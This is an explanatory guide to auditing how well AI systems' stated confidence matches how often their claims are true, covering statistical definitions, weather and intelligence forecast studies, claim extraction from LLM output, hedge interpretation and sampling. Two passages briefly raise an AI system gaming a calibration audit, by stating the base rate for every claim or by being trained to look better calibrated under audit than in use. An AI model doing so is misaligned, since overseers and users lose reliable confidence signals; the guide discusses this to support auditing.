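# Auditing the Calibration of AI Claims

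## Why calibration can be checked only over many claims

A calibration audit compares a source's stated confidence in its claims with how often those claims turn out to be true. The source may be a weather forecaster, an intelligence analyst or an AI system. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, hedge many of their claims, either with numbers ("90% sure") or with words ("probably"), and anyone who acts on such a claim needs to know how reliable the stated confidence is. If a system gives 80% confidence to many claims and about 80% of them are true, its users can trust that figure, but if only half are true, they should adjust it downward. Meteorologists developed much of the method during the twentieth century to check their own rain forecasts, and statisticians later supplied exact definitions.

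### One claim and a hundred claims

Suppose an AI system assigns 90% confidence to the claim that a certain bridge opened in 1932, but the bridge opened in 1934. This error alone doesn't show that the 90% was wrong, because even for a perfectly calibrated system, one in ten claims made with 90% confidence would be false.

How much the error counts against the system depends on how much more likely an overconfident system was to make it. Suppose a calibrated system is right on 90% of the claims to which it gives 90%, while an overconfident system gives 90% equally often but is right on only 60% of those claims. The calibrated system had a 10% chance of getting the bridge wrong and the overconfident system had a 40% chance, so the error shifts the odds towards overconfidence by 4 to 1. Statisticians call this figure a likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the user's prior odds. A user who began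 by thinking the system nine times as likely to be calibrated as overconfident would now put the odds at 9 to 4, which is still a 69% probability that it is calibrated. A true claim shifts the odds even less, by 90 to 60, or 1.5 to 1, towards calibration.

The ratios for independent claims multiply, so weak evidence adds up. Ten claims at 90% often aren't enough to tell the two systems apart. Eight true out of ten favour the calibrated system by about 1.6 to 1, while seven favour the overconfident one by a little under 4 to 1. If 60 out of a hundred are true, the evidence favours the overconfident system by more than thirty trillion to one, enough to outweigh any reasonable prior opinion. This case is easy because 60% is far from 90%. A system that is right 87% of the time when it states 90% takes many more claims to detect. The ratios also multiply only if the errors are unrelated, and a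 hundred claims drawn from one faulty table would carry far less information than a hundred separate ones.

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of research on human judgement, makes the same point with a more extreme example. Someone who gives a proposition a probability of .7 has not necessarily made a bad assessment if it proves false. But if they give .7 to each of 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 prove true, their assessments are clearly bad.

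A single claim can refute a system's calibration only if the system gave it 100% and it was false, or gave it 0% and it was true, because a calibrated system never makes either error. Below 100%, a false claim is stronger evidence against calibration the closer the stated confidence is to 100%. At 99% confidence, a system that is wrong 40% of the time is 40 times as likely to make a false claim as a calibrated system is, and at 99.9% it is 400 times as likely. If a system reports only whole percentages, its "100%" might mean 99.6%, so one false claim at that level would be strong evidence against its calibration but would not refute it.

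### What calibration means

A claim's stated confidence is the probability a system assigns to the claim being true, whether the system gives a number or a reader has to infer one from its words. If a set contains *n* claims with stated confidence *c*, and *k* of those are true, the set is calibrated at that level when *k*/*n* = *c*. The set as a whole is calibrated when this holds at every confidence level in it. The calibration gap of a set is its mean stated confidence minus the share of its claims that are true. The overconfident system above has a gap of 30 percentage points on its 90% claims.

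With one claim, the fraction that is true, *k*/*n*, can only be 0 or 1, so a single claim at 90% cannot meet the definition, whatever its outcome. Seven such claims cannot meet it either, since 6.3 of them would have to be true. In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) define a forecaster as well calibrated if, for every forecast *x* that the forecaster uses, the frequency of rain on days with that forecast equals *x*. They say this frequency can be read as a limit over an infinite run of days, the actual count in a finite run, or the opinion of an observer comparing forecasters. An auditor has only the finite count, which serves as evidence about a larger body of claims, including ones the system has yet to make.

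Checking calibration does not require a "true probability" for any single claim. The statistician A. P. Dawid makes this argument for weather forecasts in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). Their calibration can be checked using only the forecasts and records of whether it rained. The true chance of rain on a given day could be defined as the frequency of rain on all days alike in every relevant respect, but Dawid doubts that anyone could identify those days in practice, or that two forecasters would agree on them.

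Calibration over a set of claims doesn't show how reliable any particular claim in the set is. Imagine 100 claims stated with 80% confidence, half of them well-known dates and half obscure statistics. If all 50 dates and 30 of the 50 statistics are true, then 80 of the 100 claims are true and the set is perfectly calibrated. Yet a reader who relies on one of the statistics faces a 40% risk of error, rather than the 20% that the stated confidence implies. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a similar result from a 1960 experiment in which five people listened for words through noise and rated how sure they were of what they had heard. All five looked well calibrated over the whole set of words, but they tended to be overconfident on the words that were hard to make out and underconfident on the easy ones.

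Dawid proved that a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, and who learns each day's outcome before forecasting the next, must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. The forecaster must be equally certain of this for any selection of days, as long as each day is chosen before its outcome. A forecaster's confidence in its own calibration is therefore weak evidence, since any consistent forecaster would have it regardless of the record. Auditors also need to choose days before the outcomes, because someone who picks days after seeing whether it rained can pick only dry ones, and any forecaster who gave rain a chance on those days will seem to have overestimated it.

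Dawid found the theorem troubling because real forecasters are often miscalibrated and know it. He concluded that they should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as they would the output of a statistical program. In a comment printed with Dawid's article, the statistician Joseph Kadane asked which finite run of events should persuade anyone that a forecaster is miscalibrated, since no finite run constrains a long-run limit. The objection is mathematically correct, so an auditor cannot rely on the long-run definition alone. The auditor must also state how improbable a finite record would have to be for a calibrated system before rejecting the assumption that the system is calibrated. The 60 true claims out of 100 would be improbable enough by any such threshold, but seven out of ten would not.

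### Calibration, accuracy and informativeness

Calibration differs from accuracy, which is the share of claims that are true, though people easily confuse the two. A system that assigns each claim a 60% probability and is right on 60% of them is calibrated but not very accurate. If it were right on 95% of its claims while assigning each a 70% probability, it would be very accurate but badly calibrated, with a gap of minus 25 points.

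Informativeness is a separate quality that describes how well the stated confidences distinguish true claims from false ones. If it rains on 30% of days in a town and a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every morning, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated over the year, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. DeGroot and Fienberg call such a forecaster well calibrated "but clearly useless" to anyone who already knows the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. An AI system could use the same strategy to get a good audit result, a problem that a later section discusses.

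A forecaster can also be informative but miscalibrated. One who says 60% before every rainy day and 40% before every dry day separates the two perfectly but is miscalibrated at both levels. A listener who has seen the record can correct for this by reading 60% as "rain" and 40% as "dry". No such correction is possible for the forecaster who always says 30%, because the forecast is the same on rainy and dry days.

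DeGroot and Fienberg turned the difference into an ordering, which they call refinement. One calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if the second one's forecasts could be produced by passing the first one's through a random process that adds no knowledge of the weather and keeps the result calibrated. In the same town, suppose a better forecaster says 10% on half of the days and 50% on the other half, and is calibrated at both levels. Anyone can turn these forecasts into a constant 30% by replacing each with the average, but no procedure can recover the original forecasts from the constant. Among calibrated forecasters, the constant one is the least refined, and the most refined is the one who says only 0% or 100% and is always right. The ordering is only partial, so many pairs in between cannot be ranked this way.

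In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, graded 1,951 weather predictions by how certain they were. According to Lichtenstein and colleagues, 98.5% of the predictions graded "almost certain" came true, compared with 93.8% of the "normal" ones and 78.7% of the "doubtful" ones. Cooke could therefore rank predictions well, but his grades didn't stand for specific probabilities, so the results can't show whether he was calibrated.

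Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed scoring forecasts by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, a measure now called the Brier score, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. In a worked example with rain on three occasions out of ten, the actual forecasts scored 0.19 on Brier's original scale, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Stating 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Brier also compared 85 forecasts with what happened. Rain followed 7% of the forecasts below 20% and half of those at 80% or above, so the forecasts were informative, but their probabilities needed rescaling. Brier added that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies cannot by itself show how useful the forecasts are, since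 this also depends on how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0% or 100%.

### Rain forecasts in the United States

Rain forecasts are almost ideal for a calibration audit because forecasters make them every day and can check them against a gauge within hours. US forecasters had been attaching probabilities to their public rain forecasts since 1965 when Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* that they could do so reliably.

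The largest set of data supporting that view comes from the Weather Bureau, which compared forecasts with outcomes at sites across the country from April 1967 to March 1968. Lichtenstein and colleagues plotted a quarter of the data, using more than 16,800 forecasts for each curve. Stated probability and observed frequency differed by an average of 3 percentage points for the first period after the forecast and 5 points for the third.

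Smaller studies found worse calibration. Murphy and Winkler collected 7,188 assessments of the chance of rain the next day from forecasters in Seattle and in Great Falls, Montana, half made before the forecasters saw a computer's prediction and half after. The stated probabilities tended to be too high. Murphy attributed the better nationwide figures to the practice forecasters had gained over the years and to the use of ordinary working forecasts, whereas some of the earlier data came from experiments.

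How well calibrated a set of forecasts appears can depend on how the outcomes are defined. Forecasters in Hartford, Connecticut, made 3,174 precipitation forecasts for six-hour periods and 2,936 for twelve-hour periods. It was unclear whether they had counted a trace, less than a hundredth of an inch, as precipitation, so Winkler and Murphy analysed all the forecasts both ways. The six-hour probabilities were too high when traces were excluded, and the twelve-hour probabilities were too low when traces were counted. The other two combinations showed very good calibration. Most of the things an AI system makes claims about are far less simple than precipitation.

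Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people in most tasks other than weather forecasting were poorly calibrated, and usually overconfident. Unlike most people, forecasters state probabilities daily and soon see the results, though the review left open how much of their skill came from that practice.

### Canadian intelligence forecasts

Geopolitical forecasts are harder to audit than rain forecasts because they concern one-off events, are often loosely worded, and can take months to resolve. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, nevertheless audited forecasts from a division of the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit that covered the Middle East and Africa. Between March 2005 and December 2011, the division's 15 analysts gave numerical probabilities for their forecasts in internal versions of their reports, using a nine-point scale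 from 0/10 to 10/10.

Most of the work was deciding what to score. The reports contained 3,881 judgements, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts and the rest were explanations or forecasts of the form "if X happens, Y is likely". Of the unconditional forecasts, 1,943 had numbers attached; the others used words such as "could" and "might", which the analysts thought too vague to translate into numbers. Two outside experts then coded what had happened, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both of them coded. About a fifth of the forecasts with numbers had no clear outcome, usually because the wording was too imprecise, and after a few further exclusions 1,514 remained.

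In 94% of their forecasts, the analysts gave the actual outcome a probability above 50%. Their average stated probability matched the overall frequency of events to within one percentage point. At individual probability levels, however, the typical deviation was 12.7 points, because events they thought likely happened more often than they said, and events they thought unlikely happened less often. These errors cancelled in the average, so an auditor who compares only the two overall averages can miss them. Mandel and Barnes call this pattern underconfidence and suspect that it comes from a professional norm of caution. It was more marked on forecasts that expert coders judged harder or more important to policy.

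A forecaster who gave all 1,514 events the same probability, equal to the overall frequency of the events, would have been perfectly calibrated and so would have beaten the analysts on that measure. But that forecaster's Brier score would have been 0.240, against 0.074 for the analysts (on the modern scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better). The analysts' forecasts accounted for 76% of the variance in outcomes, while the constant forecast would have accounted for none.

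The excluded cases are a weak point, since vague forecasts might well be the inaccurate ones. When Mandel and Barnes put the unclear outcomes back in with partial values, the Brier score rose to 0.090, and when they counted the unnumbered forecasts as fifty-fifty, it rose to 0.097. Both are still good scores, though reading "might" as fifty-fifty is itself a guess. They also tried moving forecasts towards the extremes, so that 75% became 90% and 90% became 100%, which cut the typical deviation to 4.6 points. New forecasts would probably gain less, because they chose the correction and measured its benefit on the same forecasts. They advise other organisations to study their own records before copying it. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up by the same researchers, translated words such as "likely" into numbers and could code 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts. It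 again found very good calibration and underconfidence.

### Claims that have no short check

A person who supervises an AI system can check much of its output directly, by running the code, looking up the date or opening the cited page. A forecast cannot be checked until the outcome is known. An aggregate judgement, such as "taken together, these forty studies probably show no effect" or "this program probably has no serious security flaw", may be impossible to check without redoing all the work. The supervisor can read the system's reasons, but it is hard to tell whether they support 90% confidence or only 60%.

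The supervisor can, however, look at similar claims that the system made with the same stated confidence and that somebody has since checked. Mandel and Barnes similarly recommend that intelligence agencies keep scorecards, because a habit such as overconfidence is hard to detect when a reviewer takes cases one at a time. They also list reasons why agencies seldom do so: analysts rarely state numbers, nobody routinely tracks outcomes, and some people may fear the results. The first two obstacles apply to AI systems as well. The record also supports a new claim only as far as that claim resembles the old ones, and where checks are slow or expensive, there are few old claims to compare it with.

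The auditor therefore starts by defining the audit population, the full set of claims the audit is meant to cover, and splitting the system's output into separate claims, each with a stated confidence. The auditor then samples these claims without regard to how they turned out and labels each one true or false. The labels and confidences are used to compute the calibration gap and summary measures such as the expected calibration error (the average size of the gap across confidence levels). The auditor also works out how far chance could account for the result, given the number of claims and how closely they are related. The auditor then repeats the comparison within each type of claim, putting the most effort into the types that decisions depend on. Finally, the auditor examines whether the system's training gave it a way, or a reason, to look better calibrated in the audit than it is in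 use.

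## Turning a system's output into claims that can be scored

AI systems rarely output a list of claims with probabilities attached. Auditors have to turn the output into one, and how they do this can change the measured calibration by tens of percentage points.

### Defining the audit population

A usable definition of the audit population specifies the users, tasks, period and model version. An auditor can work out which logs to collect from "claims about drug interactions that version 3.1 gave to one hospital's pharmacists, in English, between January and March", but "our chatbot's claims" is too loose for that.

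Calibration can differ between users of the same model, depending on the language they use. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) tested 23 variants of open models in seven languages. The models were better calibrated in English than in any other language except French, where the difference was not statistically significant. Calibration can also differ between versions of a model. In the same tests, instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, generally improved the calibration of the confidence that models put into words but worsened that of their internal probabilities. A change of setting can count as a change of version too. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5 hedged more accurately when it reasoned at some length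 before answering than when it barely reasoned.

Most published calibration figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Benchmarks make claims easy to check, but their questions may be unlike the ones users ask, and calibration can depend heavily on the questions. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024), Llama 3 8B, a small open model of the time, rated its confidence in each of its own claims from 0 to 10. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 26.8 percentage points on biographies of people in Wikipedia, 3.5 on questions about 38 hand-picked topics, and 5.3 on subjects drawn from real conversations with chatbots. The model and method were the same each time, so an auditor who had only the biographies would have greatly overestimated the error on the other two sets.

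The auditor's prompt can also produce a set of claims that no user would see. Tao and colleagues put short factual questions to Claude Sonnet 4 and converted the hedges in its answers into probabilities. With the bare question, the ECE was 54 points. When the prompt also told the model to hedge if unsure, the ECE fell to 20. Few users add such an instruction, so the first figure is the relevant one for an ordinary chatbot, unless the company that runs it has put the instruction into its standing prompt, in which case the second is. Logs of real use are the safest source of claims. If privacy prevents their use, the auditor can collect realistic questions and run them with the same prompt, tools and settings as the product.

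### From one sentence to two scorable claims

*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2025), a study of how radiologists hedge, gives this example of a sentence from a report: "The opacity at lower right corner is likely pneumonia and possibly edema." An opacity is a pale patch on the image, and edema is a build-up of fluid. Suppose an AI system that drafts X-ray reports wrote this sentence.

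The auditor first splits each sentence of the output into single claims. *CREDENCE* (2026) sets four requirements for a good split: each claim contains at most one checkable assertion, the claims together cover the whole sentence, every person or thing in the sentence appears in some claim, and no two claims say nearly the same thing. For example, a sentence saying that a patch may be pneumonia or may be edema yields two hedged claims, one for each diagnosis, and an unhedged claim that there is a patch. The auditor should decide in advance whether to include unhedged claims in the audit and, if so, assign them a stated confidence close to 100%.

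Each claim must also make sense by itself, since nobody can check "it is edema" without knowing what "it" is. Splitting can also stop too early and leave two facts in one claim. *IUQ* (2026) gives the example of an extracted claim that a man "was born in 1976, in Osaka, Japan", where the year could be right and the city wrong.

Language models now do most of the work of extracting claims, and do it well. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 extracted claims by hand, though these came from only 15 answers. One claim misstated the original answer, and the model had missed three others. An audit also needs each hedge to stay with the right claim. If the model swaps "likely" and "possibly", it extracts the claims correctly but gives them the wrong confidence. When Wang and colleagues had a small model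 extract findings together with their hedges, it was right 97% of the time on X-ray reports and 91% on the more detailed reports of CT scans.

The auditor next removes the hedge from each claim and writes down the condition under which the claim counts as true. "The patch is possibly edema" is true of almost any patch, so a checker who left the hedge in would mark nearly every "possibly" claim as true. For the pneumonia claim, the condition could be that a CT scan within 12 hours shows pneumonia at that spot. Wang and colleagues judged X-ray reports against CT reports from the same 12-hour window, because CT shows more detail. The auditor should settle borderline cases before seeing any results, for instance by deciding that pneumonia elsewhere in the lung would not count. When a CT report itself hedges, Wang and colleagues replace the true-or-false label with the probability that the report's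 phrase means a chance above 50%. A simpler rule is to mark such claims as unresolved.

Finally, the auditor records the hedge word for word and converts it into a number. If the conversion table gives 70% for "likely" and 25% for "possibly", the sentence becomes two rows:

| Claim | Counts as true if | Hedge | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch is pneumonia | CT within 12 hours shows pneumonia at that spot | "likely" | 70% |
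| The patch is edema | CT within 12 hours shows edema at that spot | "possibly" | 25% |

If the scan shows pneumonia and no edema, the labels are 1 for pneumonia and 0 for edema. Each row should also include the model version, the date and the answer the claim came from, since claims in the same answer are often right or wrong together.

### Why a whole answer is not the sum of its claims

Scoring the sentence as a whole would be less work, but its overall confidence is unclear. If the sentence counts as true only when both claims are, then with confidences of 70% and 25%, its probability could be anywhere from 0% to 25%, depending on how often the two conditions occur together. Long answers make this worse, since ten independent claims at 90% have only a 35% chance of all being true.

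*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* scores an answer by the share of its claims that are true, rather than marking the whole answer right or wrong. An answer is calibrated if this share matches its confidence, which can be measured as the average confidence of its claims. But errors on single claims can cancel out in the average. Suppose every answer contains one claim at 90% confidence and one at 50%, and both kinds of claim are true 70% of the time. Across all answers, the average confidence and the share of true claims are both 70%, so the answers look perfectly calibrated even though the 90% claims are overconfident by 20 points and the 50% claims are underconfident by 20.

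Calibration can also be perfect by claim but not by answer. Suppose half the answers contain a 90% claim and a 50% claim, and the other half contain two 90% claims. The 90% claims are always true in the first kind of answer and true 85% of the time in the second, so exactly 90% of them are true overall. If half of the 50% claims are also true, calibration by claim is perfect. But the first kind of answer has an average confidence of 70% with 75% of its claims true, and the second has an average confidence of 90% with 85% true.

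The first pattern is more common in practice. In the 2024 experiments, calibration error was generally larger when measured by claim than by answer. For Llama 3 8B's biographies, with confidence measured by agreement between repeated samples, the ECE was 10.0 points by claim and 5.6 by answer. People who act on an AI system's answer often rely on one date or one diagnosis in it, so an audit meant to help them should score claims.

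### Getting a number out of the system

Many claims carry no number and no clear hedge, and researchers have three main ways of getting a probability from the system anyway.

The simplest way to get a probability is to ask for one, typically by prompting the system for its best guess and the probability that the guess is correct. This works with any system, although Terranova and colleagues found that models tend to answer in multiples of five.

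Another way to estimate a model's confidence in an answer is to read its token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. A common score for an answer is the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. Companies often hide these probabilities, and outside multiple-choice tests the scores partly measure how natural the wording is.

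The auditor can also ask the model the same question several times and count how often it gives the same answer. Counting is harder with long answers, because a new sample may not mention the claim. If three of ten samples support a claim, one contradicts it and six omit it, the confidence is 30% when omissions count against the claim and 75% when they are ignored. In the biographies by Llama 3 8B, the first rule gave an ECE of 10.0 points and the second 37.4. *DECK* (2026) still lists matching claims across reworded samples as an open problem, along with deciding which tokens express a given claim.

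None of these methods is best everywhere. On multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues found token probabilities the best calibrated, followed by agreement between samples, then hedges, then numbers the model stated. When they removed the answer options for a smaller group of models, hedges did better than token probabilities, but both did very poorly, with ECEs of 49 and 54 points respectively.

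Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how far such comparisons depend on the protocol, meaning the full set of measurement choices. They tested five open models on four sets of questions. For each of the 20 combinations, they kept the answers, the model's stated probabilities and the labels fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they read its token probability. One version used the bare question. The other used the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a guess and a probability.

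The average token score rose from 0.149 with the bare question to 0.732 with the full prompt. With the bare question, the average score was below the share of correct answers in 18 of the 20 combinations, and with the full prompt it was above that share in all 20. Kim and Kang also compared the ECE of the stated probabilities with that of the token scores. With the bare question, the two differed by 0.304 on average, and changing the prompt changed this difference by 0.287. In 8 of the 20 combinations, it also changed which method had the lower ECE.

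The marking rule also mattered. Requiring an exact match with the reference answer, instead of accepting answers that contain it, changed the difference by 0.181 with the bare question but by only 0.005 with the full prompt. These were short answers from fairly small models, though the effect of the prompt also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters. *Token-Level Verification under Controlled Evaluation* reports a related result for hard mathematics problems. Token-based scores had seemed to rank a correct solution above a wrong one at least 80% of the time, but under stricter conditions they did so only 60–75% of the time.

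Kim and Kang recommend reporting the full prompt and checking confidence under the prompt actually used. An ECE published without its protocol is hard to interpret, and comparing two such figures from different studies is nearly meaningless.

### Asking afterwards measures something else

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a bridge "probably" opened in 1932. An auditor later shows the model this claim, asks how likely it is to be true, and gets 95%. If 95% of the claims given that number are true, the number is calibrated, but the user saw only the word "probably". A user who took that to mean 70% would be less confident than they should be, and an audit of the later numbers would miss this.

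Asking a model to rate a claim afterward can also change its confidence. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, argue that seeing a claim can raise a model's confidence in it, especially when the model has little information about the subject. A model with no information about a person might give 60% to a birth year of 1980 and, asked separately, 60% to 1990. They also found that the answer a model was most likely to write matched the one it rated highest when checking candidates on only 592 of 1,000 trivia questions. Kim and Kang found that when a correct answer used an accepted but nonstandard form of a name, replacing it with the standard form raised the stated confidence by 11 points on average.

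*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes a model's intrinsic confidence in a claim from the decisiveness of the sentence that states it. Intrinsic confidence is high if the model's repeated answers seldom contradict the claim. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to the claim after reading the sentence. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 means the two are unrelated, so an auditor can't substitute one for the other.

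An auditor should test the system's probability if software uses it to decide whether to show an answer, and the hedge in the text if a person reads the answer. Recording both is fine as long as they stay in separate columns.

### Putting a number on "likely"

The auditor first has to find the hedges, including less obvious ones than "probably" and "maybe". The extraction instructions in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) also count phrases such as "sounds familiar" and "is what comes to mind".

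A fixed table that assigns one number to each phrase is easy to use and easy for others to check, but people disagree about what the phrases mean. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 142 radiologists in which 4.9% took "possibly" to mean a probability of 0–5%, 17.6% took it to mean 10–25%, and 16.9% took it to mean 25–75%. Interpretations also vary by language. Terranova and colleagues found that Italian and Hindi speakers read expressions of low certainty as more confident than most other groups did, while Japanese speakers read expressions of high certainty as less confident.

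Wang and colleagues therefore treat each phrase as a distribution, a curve showing how much weight each probability gets. For example, the curve for "maybe" is a hump centred on 50%. If the auditor sorts confidence into five equal bands, about 30% of a "maybe" claim counts in the middle band, 25% in each neighbouring band and 10% in each outer band.

Spreading a hedge over several probability bands is closer to how people read it, but it changes what the ECE means. Suppose a system hedges every claim with "maybe" and half of the claims are true. The ECE is zero if the auditor scores "maybe" as exactly 50%, but about 17 points if the auditor spreads it over the five bands, because half of the claims are true in every band, including the lowest and the highest. Spreading therefore penalizes the system for using a vague word. That may be fair, since vague words leave readers guessing, but the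 result isn't comparable with an ECE computed from exact numbers. Terranova and colleagues used distributions for hedges and exact numbers for the other methods, so the methods in their ranking weren't scored in quite the same way.

The score also depends on whose meanings the auditor uses for phrases such as "likely". Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on science questions. Its ECE was 20 points with phrases and meanings from a survey of 123 people, most of them undergraduates, and 11 points with a list of phrases and meanings that GPT-4o had written itself. The lower figure is of little use to readers who don't have the model's list. An auditor can also put off converting phrases to probabilities and report that, say, 62% of the claims marked "likely" were true, which lets readers compare the figure with their own understanding of the word.

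*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed leaving the interpretation entirely to readers. A reader studies a long answer and then gives probabilities for the possible answers to a related question, using only what the text says. The text is calibrated for that reader if those probabilities are calibrated. Band and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, to write such texts. The ECE was 11.6 points for human readers and 10.8 for a language model acting as the reader.

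This approach needs no table of phrases, and it captures the effect of tone and context, which a table misses. But the result depends on the reader as well as the system, and a careless reader can make a well-hedged text look poorly calibrated. Band and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark questions are only a proxy for the decisions people really face, and that many of the model's confidence statements were plain percentages, which are easy to read.

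### Claims that drop out

Some claims never get a label, and leaving them out is harmless only if they resemble the claims that remain. Usually they don't.

Suppose a system makes 100 claims at 80% confidence, of which 64 prove true, 16 prove false and 20 can't be checked. If the auditor drops the 20, 64 of the remaining 80 claims are true, or 80%, and the calibration gap is zero. If all 20 are false, the system is overconfident by 16 points, and if all are true, it is underconfident by 4. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sorts claims into supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual, and treats the last three as unsupported. That is sensible for a filter meant to let through only well-founded claims, but in a calibration audit it would count all 20 as false and make the worst case the finding. It is more honest to report the whole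 range, from 4 points underconfident to 16 points overconfident, and then try to narrow it by looking harder for evidence on a random sample of the 20.

Vague claims often drop out of an audit because nobody can write a truth condition for them. "The treatment may help some patients," for example, is hard to refute. If a system becomes vague mainly where it knows least, the remaining claims are the easier ones, and the system looks better than it is, as may have happened with the Canadian intelligence analysts. Vague claims that stay in can also make a system look better. Band and colleagues found that their trained models made more claims that were imprecise but correct, which raised the measured accuracy.

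A refusal contains no claim, so the auditor should leave it out of the calibration gap but still count it. Suppose a system answers 100 questions with 90% confidence each and gets 63 of 70 easy ones and 15 of 30 hard ones right, which makes it overconfident by 12 points. A new version refuses the 30 hard questions and gives the same answers to the rest, so its gap is zero. Users may well be better off, but the system's confidence is no better calibrated than before on the questions it still answers. Comparing the two versions on the questions that both answer would show this. Tao and colleagues leave refusals out of the ECE, but count them as zero confidence when they measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which gives a system credit for refusing questions it can't answer correctly.

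Technical failures can also exclude some kinds of answers more than others. Kim and Kang dropped an answer if their software could not read the guess or the probability. In the worst case, this removed about 10% of a model's answers, often because a long answer reached the length limit before the model stated its probability.

Leaving out forecasts that are still open causes a subtler bias. For example, a system might make 100 forecasts, each giving a 60% chance that some event will happen within a year. If 60 of the events will happen, spread evenly over the year, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. After six months, 30 events have happened, and the other 70 forecasts are still open because their events have six months left. An auditor who scores only the resolved forecasts finds that all 30 came true and concludes that the system is underconfident by 40 percentage points. Forecasts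 that something will last the year have the opposite problem, because they can fail early but can't succeed until the year ends.

The remedy is to select forecasts by deadline. An audit in June would include every forecast whose deadline fell before June and leave out those with later deadlines, even if their outcome is already known. This removes the bias, but an audit of a new system then covers only short-range forecasts, and its result may not hold for forecasts that reach years ahead.

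## Choosing which claims to check and deciding whether they are true

The auditor now has a table of claims with stated confidences, but hasn't yet labeled which claims are true. Labeling every claim usually takes too much time, because an expert may need minutes or hours for each one, so the auditor checks a sample. A badly chosen sample or careless labels can make a calibration gap appear where none exists, or hide a real one.

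### Why the draw has to be random

Reviewers can label every claim correctly and still misjudge a system's calibration because of which claims they chose to check. Suppose a system makes 1,000 claims at 90% confidence and 900 of them are true, so it is calibrated. Reviewers who check whatever looks wrong might pick 200 claims that include 70 of the 100 false ones. Only 65% of their sample is true, so the system seems overconfident by 25 points. Other reviewers might save time by checking the 500 claims that a quick search can settle. If 490 of those are true, the system seems underconfident by 8 points.

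Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a cancer scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Among people with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But only one in ten people with normal scans had a biopsy, so about 50 of the 400 probably have the disease. Scaling up the abnormal group in the same way gives about 67 cases, so the scan probably caught about 67 of 117, or 57%.

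This correction is unreliable when reviewers have checked few of the unsuspicious cases. If the 40 biopsies had found two cases instead of five, the corrected figure would be 77%, and with one case it would be 87%. An auditor who mostly checks doubtful claims has the same problem, because the result for all the claims that looked fine then depends on a few labels.

The remedy is to give every claim a known, nonzero chance of selection and let a random number generator choose. The chances need not be equal. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard estimator for such samples, the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. It divides each label by the claim's chance of selection, adds up the results and divides by the total number of claims. A true claim that had a 1 in 5 chance of selection counts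 as five true claims, and one that had a 1 in 50 chance counts as fifty. The auditor can therefore check doubtful claims more often without biasing the estimate, as long as every claim had some chance of selection, because weighting cannot make up for claims that had none.

The auditor also has to keep every claim selected for the sample. Replacing a claim that is hard to check with an easier one brings the bias back, so the hard claim should stay in the sample, labeled "unresolved" if necessary.

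*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) shows how little an auditor can learn about a whole set of claims by checking some of them, unless those are chosen at random. If an auditor has checked 100 of 1,000 claims and found 80 true, then between 80 and 980 of the 1,000 are true, depending on how many of the unchecked 900 are true. If the 100 were chosen at random, both extremes are still possible but very improbable.

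### Sampling within confidence levels

An auditor can often do better than a plain random draw by first sorting the claims by stated confidence, then drawing at random within each level. Statisticians call such groups strata. If level *j* contains *N<sub>j</sub>* of the *N* claims, and *k<sub>j</sub>* of the *n<sub>j</sub>* claims checked there are true, the estimated share of true claims overall is

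θ̂ = Σ<sub>j</sub> (*N<sub>j</sub>* / *N*) × (*k<sub>j</sub>* / *n<sub>j</sub>*).

The auditor weights each confidence level by its share of the audit population, regardless of how many claims were checked at that level. Suppose a system makes 8,000 claims at 90% confidence and 2,000 at 60%. The auditor checks 50 from each level and finds that 40 of the 90% claims and 30 of the 60% claims are true. The weighted share of true claims is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76%. The mean stated confidence of all 10,000 claims is 84%, so the calibration gap is 8 points. Pooling the 100 checked claims without weights would give a mean confidence of 75%, a true share of 70% and a gap of 5 points, because the sample contains too many of the well-calibrated 60% claims.

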